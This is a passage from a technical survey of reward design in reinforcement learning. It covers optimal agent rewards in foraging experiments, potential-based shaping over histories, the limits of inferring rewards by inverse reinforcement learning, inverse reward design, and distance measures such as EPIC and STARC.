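With the designer reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps. It would have eaten about 700 times as many by moving at random. According to Sorg, it tends to get stuck searching the same location repeatedly. In its model, the bird can find a worm by chance on any visit to a cell, even one where it has found a worm before, but a worm never actually returns to a cell until the bird has eaten one somewhere else. A reward of zero for everything would make all actions tie, so the bird would move at random and do much better than with the designer reward.

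The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the recency term. The recency term needs this much weight because it must outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food as well as encourage exploration.

Part of the gain comes from information rather than the reward itself. To compute c, the agent must remember when it last took each action, and this is close to the information missing from the bird's view of the world. The planner with the designer reward had no such memory. The experiment shows that a reward can give an agent some memory with little computation, but it doesn't show how well a reward without memory could have done. The fully informed planner in the last row still performed about 55% better.

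### Why rewards of unit length were enough

The weights 0.147 and 0.989 are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Sorg and colleagues could limit their search to this circle because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the planner's choices. This remains true with the recency term, since c depends on the bird's history and not on the weights.

In the second experiment, the argument holds only approximately. The planner stopped refining its values once they changed by less than 0.0001, and it treated actions whose values differed by less than that as tied. Because this threshold is an absolute number, like UCT's exploration constant, scaling the rewards can change which actions the agent chooses. If the designer multiplied both weights by 0.0000001, for example, all actions would tie and the bird would move at random. Rewards of unit length are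 large enough that the threshold matters little.

### Rewards that tie in one environment but not in another

Two more foraging experiments in the same paper come close to providing a measured example of performance-equivalence. In both, the planner's model includes an assumption that is false in one part of the grid.

In the first environment, two cells in the middle form a dark room, and the bird cannot tell which cell it is in. With the designer reward, it keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The second environment has a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. The bird tries to push through, although walking around the fan would be faster.

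The alternative rewards combined terms for eating, the model's recent errors and rarely tried actions. The search found a large negative weight for model errors in both environments, so the bird avoids places it cannot predict. Sorg and colleagues then tested each reward in the other environment, along with a version that had rounded weights.

| Agent reward | Dark room, worms per step | Fan, worms per step |
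|---|---|---|
| Designer reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

The last three rewards are not scaled copies of one another. The ratio of the weight on eating to the penalty for model errors is 0.28 for the dark-room reward and 0.22 for the fan reward. In the dark room, all three score the same to within the margin of error, but with the fan, the dark-room reward does measurably worse. A designer who had compared them only in the dark room would have had no reason to prefer one or to expect a difference later.

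### Potentials over what the agent knows

The recency bonus depends on the bird's history, so it cannot come from an ordinary potential, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

They describe learning as a decision process. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, only how likely each one is. The state of this larger process combines the environment's current state with the whole history h of states, actions and rewards. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best policy, called Bayes-optimal, collects the most reward on average while it learns, over all the environments the agent might face. It explores only to the extent that exploring raises this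 average.

If Φ assigns a number to each history, the shaping reward for a step is

γΦ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t)

With a bounded potential, the sum telescopes and the expected return of every learning algorithm changes by the same amount, −Φ(h₀), so this kind of shaping keeps the Bayes-optimal algorithms the same. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other added reward changes the best algorithm for some set of environments. The history in the proof contains only the original rewards, because the designer knows the shaping rewards in advance and they carry no information about the environment.

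Under the theorem, shaping preserves the ranking of whole learning algorithms, but a particular Q-learner may behave differently with shaping than without it, and designers usually want it to. The theorem applies most directly when a second algorithm searches for a good learner. Lidayan and colleagues tested this case with two levers that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, assigned at random. A training algorithm adjusted a neural network that had ten pulls to work out which lever was better.

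Without shaping, the network at first tried both levers too much. Lidayan and colleagues then shaped the reward with a potential equal to the number of times the network had pulled the first lever to give a reward. The network learned to settle on a lever sooner and still converged to the optimal strategy. When they instead added the same number directly to the reward as a bonus, the network stayed with that lever even if it was the bad one, and never learned the optimal strategy.

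**Learners that settle on a policy.** A designer usually takes a standard learning algorithm, rather than searching for one, and wants it to end up with a good policy. A potential over histories is riskier here because it doesn't reset when a new episode begins. Lidayan and colleagues prove that it is safe in the long run if it is bounded and never decreases. Such a potential eventually levels off, after which it can rise by at most some small ε during an episode. If the learner then settles on a policy that maximises the shaped return, that policy is within ε of the best policy for the original reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the agent should receive the remaining shaping rewards on its last step.

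One such potential is n, the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, pulling a new lever gives a shaping reward of 0.9(n + 1) − n, or 0.9 − 0.1n, and pulling an old one gives −0.1n. A new lever therefore gives 0.9 more, however many the agent has tried. Once the agent stops trying new levers, the shaping reward is constant and no longer favours any lever. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, DQN tried more levers with this shaping than without it and still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

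In Mountain Car, the car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When PPO received a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ended the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential kept the optimal policy but didn't help, possibly because the car loses potential each time it rolls back. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over training, never drops when the car rolls back, and with it PPO learned to reach the goal sooner. These results come from ten runs per reward in one simple task.

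**Agents with a limited horizon.** When an agent maximises its return over only k steps, the last potential doesn't cancel. If no potential is larger than Φ_max in size, this can reduce the agent's k-step return by at most 2γᵏΦ_max. With γ = 0.99 and Φ_max = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 once k reaches 299. If the agent can't tell apart returns closer than 0.1, its behaviour is then certain to stay the same only if no difference between its options is close enough to 0.1 for the last potential to move it across. For example, if two options differ by 0.12 and the last potential reduces the difference to 0.07, the agent goes from preferring one to treating them as equal. Lidayan and colleagues' conclusion that such an agent behaves the same with and without shaping is therefore slightly too strong.

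### Whether an unlimited agent can gain from a different reward

Sorg and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that separate agent rewards help only limited agents. Whether this is true depends on what "unlimited" means.

In his thesis, Sorg takes the set of all agents, meaning every rule that maps histories to actions, and picks the one with the highest designer score when its reward is R_O. Changing the reward cannot raise this agent's score, since no rule scores higher. On this reading, the conjecture is true by definition. It also gives little information about rewards, because the set includes agents that ignore their reward.

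A more informative reading is that the agent has unlimited computing power and perfectly maximises the return of whatever reward it receives. The conjecture is then false unless the agent adds up rewards as the designer does. Suppose the agent discounts with γ = 0.9, the designer doesn't discount, and the agent can have either 1 now or 2 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to the agent, so it takes 1 now, although the designer would prefer 2. If the designer raises the agent's later reward to 3, that reward is worth 1.05 to the agent, so it waits and its designer score doubles from 1 to 2.

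*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) treats the conjecture as an established result. In its definitions, the agent and the designer both average rewards over the agent's life, which rules out this counterexample.

The agent must also have a complete view of the world and correct beliefs about it. The bird in the second foraging experiment could plan to any depth, but a different reward still raised its score more than 8,000-fold because its view of the world was incomplete. An agent with perfect computation but wrong beliefs about which environments are likely can also gain from a reward that corrects its exploration.

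The first foraging experiment supports the conjecture where these conditions hold. From depth 8 on, the bird could see and plan for everything that mattered, and the search found no better reward than the designer's. The bird discounted future rewards while the designer didn't, but the shortest path to the worm was best for both. At depth 0, no reward could help the bird, so a limited agent doesn't always gain from a different reward.

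All these comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find the better reward. Bratman and colleagues included it by having the agent learn its own reward while it acted, then comparing agents that took the same time per decision. In a small foraging grid, planners that looked fewer steps ahead but also learned a reward did better than deeper planners with the designer reward, up to about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, it was better to use all the time for planning with the designer reward, which led to optimal behaviour at a depth of 11. In Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision in one setting, but it still led to better play for the same total time.

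## What behaviour can reveal about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. For example, a driver's steering might reveal how the driver weighs speed against comfort, and a robot could then optimise the same reward. But many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even an observer with unlimited data can only narrow the reward down to a class. The size of that class depends on the kind of data and on what the observer already knows about the agent.

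### When ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues model a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns what an observer would learn from unlimited data, such as the agent's exact policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the observer cannot distinguish the two rewards with any amount of this data. A second function, g, returns whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g.

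If the observer of an agent in the four-cell corridor cannot tell the original reward from the version shaped with Φ = −V*, they can still compute an optimal policy from either one. But the choice matters for training a greedy Q-learner whose table starts at zero, because this learner may stay in cell 1 for ever under the shaped reward.

Processing the data cannot remove ambiguity about the reward. For example, if a policy depends on the reward only through its action values, observing the policy cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same action values. Combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other leaves open.

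### Perfect agents and noisy agents

An optimal agent's behaviour reveals little about its reward. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. An observer can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so that any action it never takes must be worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that even then, the policy identifies the reward only up to optimality-preserving changes. An agent that always steps forward in the corridor might receive a reward of 1 or 1,000 for reaching the goal, or might be rewarded for each step forward.

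An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect agent does, provided that its mistakes follow a known pattern. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to the optimal action values Q*, with the temperature T as its noise level. With T = 0.1, it steps forward 67% of the time in cell 1 of the corridor, 82% in cell 2, 85% in cell 3 and 87% in cell 4. An observer who knows T can use each percentage to calculate the difference between the action values. In cell 4, 0.1 × log(0.87/0.13) gives the true difference of 0.19, whereas a perfect agent's behaviour would show only that the difference is positive.

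What remains open is potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this both for Boltzmann-rational agents and for agents that maximise their reward plus T times the entropy of their policy. For the second kind, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that could have produced a policy π:

R(s, a) = T log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s') ]

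The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and v is then the agent's value function under this reward. The corridor has eight rewards, but the policy supplies only one independent probability per cell, so the four potentials remain undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous states and actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) selects a single reward from the class by adding a normalisation constraint, but that constraint is a convention and can't show that the selected reward is the agent's own.

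If the observer doesn't know T, they again can't determine the scale of the reward. Doubling both the reward and T leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who thinks T is 1 will infer a difference of 1.9 in cell 4 instead of 0.19. The rewards that fit the policy then differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, which are exactly the changes that preserve the order of all policies.

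These results assume unlimited data, which matters most for agents that are almost perfect. With T = 0.01, the agent steps back from cell 4 only about once in 180 million visits. In practice the observer would never see this and would learn no more than from a perfect agent. Very noisy agents are also hard to learn from. With T = 10, the agent steps forward 50.5% of the time, which is difficult to distinguish from a coin toss.

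### Comparisons and lotteries

An observer can also ask a judge which of two runs is better, instead of watching an agent act. A common model of the judge's errors is again Boltzmann noise, in which the log-odds of preferring one run to another are β times the difference between their returns. Skalse and colleagues show that if the judge can compare fragments of any length, the answers reveal the exact reward of every possible transition. The observer only has to ask whether a single step is better than no step, though it is unclear whether people can answer that sensibly. If β = 1 and the judge prefers the step 73% of the time, the step's reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

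Comparisons can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy. On the slippery floor of cell 4, a reward of 1 per attempt leads to the same policy as a reward of 5 for success and −15 for a slip, but a judge who sees the outcomes will rate a slip much lower under the second.

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than one with Boltzmann noise. Suppose each run ends with one prize, and the judge always prefers prize A to prize B and B to nothing. Rewards of 10 for A and 6 for B fit these answers, and so do 10 and 1. An agent that can either take B or toss a coin for A should take B if B is worth 6 and toss the coin if B is worth 1. Asking the judge to compare lotteries distinguishes these rewards. If the judge is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A, then B is worth 60% of A.

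| Data | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect policy that mixes all optimal actions | Optimality-preserving changes | Yes |
| Noisy policy, known noise level | Shaping, S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, known noise level | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, known noise level | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
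| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete runs | As for noisy comparisons of complete runs, plus the scale | Yes |

In language-model training, comparisons with Boltzmann noise determine the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt. The scores are therefore known up to an added function f(x) of the prompt x. Adding this function does not change the optimal policy under the usual training objective.

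Noisy judges have an advantage only if their noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise do not reveal how large a difference is. If a judge errs 10% of the time, whatever the size of the difference, the error rate contains no information about the reward.

### Taking a reward to a new environment

One reason to infer a reward rather than copy the behaviour is that a reward might still be useful when the environment changes. However, ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another.

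Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B. The "stay" button keeps it where it is and the "switch" button takes it to the other room. The agent earns 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A, with γ = 0.9. It maximises reward plus entropy with T = 0.3, so it presses the better button 95% of the time. With v = 0, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward T log π(a|s), which is about −0.01 for the button the agent usually presses and −0.91 for the other. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly, even though under it being in B earns no more than being in A.

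Now someone swaps the wiring of the two buttons. An agent with the inferred reward keeps pressing "switch" in A, which now leaves it in A, and "stay" in B, which now takes it to A, so it spends most of its time in the wrong room. The inferred reward differs from the true one only by shaping, but the observer recorded the shaping term as a function of state and action, so that term still reflects the old wiring.

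Recording rewards as functions of the next state avoids this mistake, but S'-redistribution still leaves the expected reward undetermined wherever the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no data computed from action values, including every kind of policy in the table, can guarantee a reward that transfers.

Assumptions about the reward can make it easier to identify. If the observer of the two rooms knows that the reward depends only on the current room, a single environment is enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition for identifying such rewards up to an added constant, which is that every non-constant potential must produce a shaping term that depends on the action. The two rooms meet this condition because the buttons lead to different rooms. The assumption also rules out the habit-based reward, which gives different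 numbers to the two buttons in the same room.

### Learning from several environments

Without such an assumption, the observer can watch the same agent in a second environment. After the rewiring, the real agent would press "stay" in A and "switch" in B, which rules out the habit-based reward. In this example, the two policies together determine all four rewards up to an added constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each environment leaves one unknown value per state, and the two sets of values must lead to the same reward. If the environments differ enough, this determines the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough, because the agents then weigh immediate and future rewards differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test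 for this, which requires a matrix built from the two environments to have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Environments that barely pass the test are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

An exact reward is not always necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee that the learned reward transfers, even if they do not fully identify it. In games, a single pair of policies can also leave the exact reward undetermined. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that approximately preserves how one player responds to the other.

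Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even a perfect agent reveals its reward if the observer can choose the environments. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and recover them up to scale and an added constant, which no experiment can determine. The observer first builds environments in which the agent chooses between pairs of states, keeping the winners until only the best state is left, and finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for ever and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent changes its mind, and the odds at that point give the state's reward relative to the best and worst.

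One environment can test many states at once, so about 24 environments are enough to find the reward of each of 100 states to within a thousandth of the range. But for this, the observer must be able to send the agent from any state to any other with any probability, which is rarely possible.

Amin and Singh therefore also tested a version in which the observer can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the estimated value of at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. An observer who can move the walls might notice, for example, that the agent goes to a nearby square once the better one is far enough away, which reveals how much it values each.

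*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environments in which to observe a noisy agent. The method estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and the next demonstration is collected there. After an initial phase that tries every environment in turn, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside this set, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

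In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the results of trying the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent then moved at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. All the demonstrations came from simulated agents with a known noise level, in environments small enough to solve exactly.

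### Watching an agent learn

The agents so far had already settled on a policy. Even with a complete record of a Q-learner's behaviour from the start, an observer cannot distinguish a shaped reward from different starting values, because Wiewiora's equivalence makes their effects on behaviour the same. For example, a Q-learner that settles in cell 1 of the corridor may have a reward shaped with Φ = −V*, or the original reward and a table that started at −V*.

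However, an observer who knows that the table started at zero can use the record to tell them apart. Early behaviour then contains information about the potential that behaviour after convergence does not. If the learner is greedy and starts at zero, its behaviour still does not reveal the scale of the reward.

**Soft policy improvement.** Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, study a learner that computes the action values Q of its current policy π₁, including an entropy bonus, and then moves to a policy π₂ proportional to exp(Q/T). They prove that the reward

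T log π₂(a|s) + γT E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at s' ]

equals the learner's own reward up to shaping. The reason is that T log π₂ equals Q minus a number that depends only on the state. Substituting this into the equation for Q gives the true reward plus a shaping term. Two successive policies thus reveal as much as the final policy of a noisy agent, but much earlier. The observer must know both policies exactly, as well as the transition function, γ and T.

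In a small grid world, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, while an agent trained on the inferred reward reached the maximum of 5.68. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled actions from each policy and a wrong value of T. When the learner actually used soft policy improvement, the observer scored 4.68 and the learner 4.18. When the learner used Q-learning instead, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the noise. The method therefore still worked with a different kind of learner, but the observer did not outperform it.

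**Gradient learners.** Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner adjusts its policy parameters θ by policy gradient and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each update is then

θ_new − θ_old = α · D · w

where α is the learning rate, w contains the reward weights and D describes how a small change in each parameter changes the expected total of each feature. An observer who knows everything except w can find it by least squares. The solution is unique if the matrices D from all the updates together have full rank.

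This can identify the reward exactly only because the rank condition rules out shaping in advance. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it has no effect on the gradient. If some combination of the features is a shaping term, the matrix therefore lacks full rank and the weights are not unique. Knowing the learning rate matters for the same reason as knowing the noise level, because doubling w and halving α gives the same updates. Ramponi and colleagues describe a method for unknown learning rates, but the data alone then cannot determine the scale of w. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small.

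**Learners without a known algorithm.** In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the reward under weaker assumptions than a known algorithm. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss per step, relative to the best policy, goes to zero. Observing such a learner is guaranteed to reveal optimal actions, but nothing more. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. That action may be the only good one, or all actions may be equally good. The learner behaves the same way in both cases, so any estimate of the reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

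If the learner converges to a Boltzmann policy with a known noise level, the observer can estimate how much better one action is than another by counting how often the learner takes each. When the learner's own errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T', where T' is the number of steps. In tasks with more than one state, this method recovers action values, and the guarantee gives less weight to states that the learner rarely visits. The noise must also persist after the learner knows the task, because a learner that explores at first and then acts perfectly would stop revealing how bad the other actions are.

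### Telling goals from mistakes

All of these results rely on knowing how the agent turns its reward into actions. Without that knowledge, an observer can infer the wrong reward. For example, the one-step planner in the corridor chooses its direction at random until it reaches cell 4. An observer who assumes it is a perfect agent will conclude that stepping forward and stepping back are equally good in the first three cells. One reward that fits is 1 for entering the goal and −0.9 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4. An observer who infers this reward has mistaken the planner's short lookahead for a penalty on entering cell 4. A perfect agent with that reward could wander around the first three cells for ever.

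In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that behaviour alone can never determine an agent's reward. They use "planner" for the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so an observer needs a reason beyond the behaviour to prefer one pair of reward and planner to another.

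An obvious candidate is simplicity, but it favours the wrong pairs. Three simple explanations are available for any policy:

- the agent maximises a reward for doing exactly what it does;
- the agent minimises the negative of that reward;
- the agent has no preferences and follows the policy regardless of its reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a person has to describe both their goals and their typical mistakes, so it is probably more complex. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove the difficulty, because its policies across them can be treated as one large policy, which has the same three explanations.

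This is consistent with the identification theorems, which assume the planner is known. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in familiar circumstances, so someone who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour there does not need to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who wants to help the agent, because an assistant that believes the second explanation will pursue the opposite goal from one that believes the first.

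One reply is to observe people in tasks where their reward is known. If someone who is trying to win a chess game loses a queen for nothing, they have made a mistake, and enough such examples reveal how they plan. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such data to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards. The known rewards resolve the ambiguity by adding information that behaviour alone doesn't provide, but this works only if people make similar mistakes in the tasks where their reward is unknown.

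Another reply is to accept an imperfect model of the planner and ask how much its errors matter. A wrong noise level is fairly harmless because it mainly rescales the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues prove that their transfer results still hold when the noise level is wrong, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the agent is under the assumed model.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause worse errors. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 after ten steps. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't discount will infer that it values the later reward at less than 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, for any two ways of discounting that differ within the first |S| steps, some environment contains rewards that lead to the same behaviour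 under one but to different behaviour under the other.

A wrong model of behaviour can also go unnoticed. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the inferred reward is still well defined when the model is wrong, but it may not be the agent's own. In Cao and colleagues' formula, for instance, every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a matching reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent maximises reward plus entropy.

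### What an agent reward reveals about its designer

The same problem arises one level up. A designer who writes an agent reward R is also acting, and an observer can ask which designer reward R_O led to that choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the designer as noisily rational and assume that

P(R | R_O) ∝ exp( β · designer score of R in the training environment )

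so the designer probably, but not certainly, writes a reward that works well where he or she tests it. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible R_O. The written reward is thus evidence about the objective, and the agent does not have to take it literally.

Under this assumption, a designer is equally likely to write any of several performance-equivalent rewards, so the choice among them reveals nothing. The written reward also gives no information about the value of things that never occurred in training. In one example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava. The written reward may give lava a value of 0, but a designer would have been equally likely to write it whether they hated lava or loved it.

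Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across it saves 2. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected score will take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot avoid risk by giving more weight to the possible rewards under which a plan turns out badly. Such a robot walks around the lava, but it will also avoid new things that are harmless or valuable.

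The formula contains the designer score, which depends on the agent, so the observer also needs to know which agent the designer wrote the reward for. In the Fish-or-Bait experiment, the best reward for a life of 20,000 steps punished the Q-learner for eating fish, although the designer valued fish far more than worms. An observer who assumed a perfect agent would conclude that the designer dislikes fish. An observer who knew the Q-learner's limits would avoid this mistake but still couldn't tell whether the designer likes fish, because a designer who disliked them could have written the same reward. Asking the designer for a second reward, for a life of 30,000 steps, would help, since a designer who values fish would then reward the agent for eating them.

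## Comparing equivalent rewards and choosing among them

Anyone who infers or designs a reward may want to know how far it is from another, such as the true reward in a benchmark. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why the obvious test, training an agent on the first reward and scoring it by the second, can mislead. A good reward can fail because the training went wrong, and a bad reward can pass. For example, if a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the agent chooses C over B.

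Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work either. The example here uses the two rooms A and B from the previous section, with their "stay" and "switch" buttons and γ = 0.9. The room reward is 1 for each step that begins in B. The rewrite doubles this reward and shapes it with a potential of 4 in B and 0 in A. The entry reward is 1 for each move from A to B. Each cell in the table gives the reward, followed by a standard form explained below.

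| Reward | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room reward | 0 / −0.45 | 0 / 0.45 | 1 / −0.45 | 1 / 0.45 |
| Rewrite | 0 / −0.9 | 3.6 / 0.9 | −2 / −0.9 | 1.6 / 0.9 |
| Entry reward | 0 / −0.275 | 1 / 0.275 | 0 / 0.225 | 0 / −0.225 |

The room reward and the rewrite order all policies the same way, yet the straight-line distance between their original numbers is 4.7. The distance between the room reward and the entry reward is only 1.7, even though the best policy is to stay in B under the room reward and to keep switching under the entry reward.

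### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), starts by mapping each reward to the standard form

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over random actions and random next states, and M is the average of m over all states. This removes shaping. For example, a higher potential in s lowers R(s, a, s') and m(s) equally, and the formula subtracts one from the other. For the room reward, m is 0 in A and 1 in B, and M is 0.5, so staying in A gets 0 + 0 − 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. The rewrite's standard form is exactly twice that of the room reward.

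EPIC also removes the scale by computing the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. If all four transitions are equally likely, the distance from the room reward is 0 for the rewrite and 0.67 for the entry reward. EPIC is a pseudometric, which means that the distance between two different functions can be zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this makes it suitable for finding equivalent rewards whose numbers differ.

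Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) that use the transition function τ. One of their standard forms is

E[ R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') ] − V^π(s)

for any fixed policy π, such as random play. This equals Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage of action a under π. Because it averages over the next states that τ allows, it removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. The remaining steps are to divide each standard form by its size, for instance the square root of its sum of squares, and to measure the distance between the results. With random button presses, the standard forms in the two rooms are the same as EPIC's. The distance between the room reward and the entry reward is 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is twice the EPIC distance.

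STARC and EPIC treat impossible transitions differently. Suppose we modify the room reward by adding 10 for pressing "stay" in A and landing in B, which never happens. The STARC distance from the original is 0. But m(A) includes the impossible transition, so the EPIC distance is 0.86, more than for the entry reward. This calculation uses Gleave and colleagues' settings for their grid world. The problem is worse for learned rewards, because EPIC evaluates them outside their training data, where they are often inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore proposed DARD, which averages over transitions that the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD.

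EPIC is designed to include such transitions, because the reward of 10 would matter if a wiring fault made "stay" lead from A to B. STARC is the better choice for one known environment, and EPIC is meant for cases where the environment may change.

### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the return, measured by one reward, that an agent loses by optimising another. Gleave and colleagues prove that for two rewards at an EPIC distance D,

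regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward that measures the loss. K describes the coverage: no transition may be more than K times as likely under either optimal policy, at any time step, as under the coverage distribution. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, but it holds for any transition function.

The bound is very loose. In the two rooms, K is 8 if the coverage distribution is uniform over all combinations of state, action and next state. The bound then exceeds 10, the highest return the room reward allows, unless D is below about 0.01.

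Skalse and colleagues also object that the bound compares regret with the size of the reward rather than with what the agent can influence. If the buttons had hardly any effect on where the agent went, all policies would earn almost the same. Losing most of the small difference between them would then look negligible next to ‖R‖. For every STARC distance d, they prove instead that

L · range · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · range · d

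Here the range is the difference in return between the best and worst policies under the first reward. The worst-case regret is the largest loss from replacing one policy with another that has at least as high a return under the second reward. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret, and the distance is zero exactly when policies have the same order under both rewards. In the two-room example, an agent that starts in A and optimises the entry reward earns 4.7 under the room reward, where the best policy earns 9 and the worst earns 0, so the agent loses 47% of the range.

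These results require a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable. L and U depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.3 can be harmless in one environment and serious in another. EPIC cannot have a lower bound of this kind because, as Gleave and colleagues note, if every action leads to a random state, regret is always zero, no matter how different the rewards are.

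Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. It rose to 0.873 when STARC used sums of absolute values instead of squares. Estimates were less reliable in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the true reward and its negative. The method still ranked the rewards correctly, but a positive estimate in such environments doesn't prove that two rewards aren't equivalent.

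The choice of coverage also affects the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues trained agents to move around a wall to a goal, using rewards learned by four methods and a fifth reward, Mirage, which they designed to have a misleadingly low EPIC distance from the true reward. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward for three sources of transitions, followed by the agents' true returns. The test maze has the wall in a different place.

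| Reward | Random agent | Expert | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
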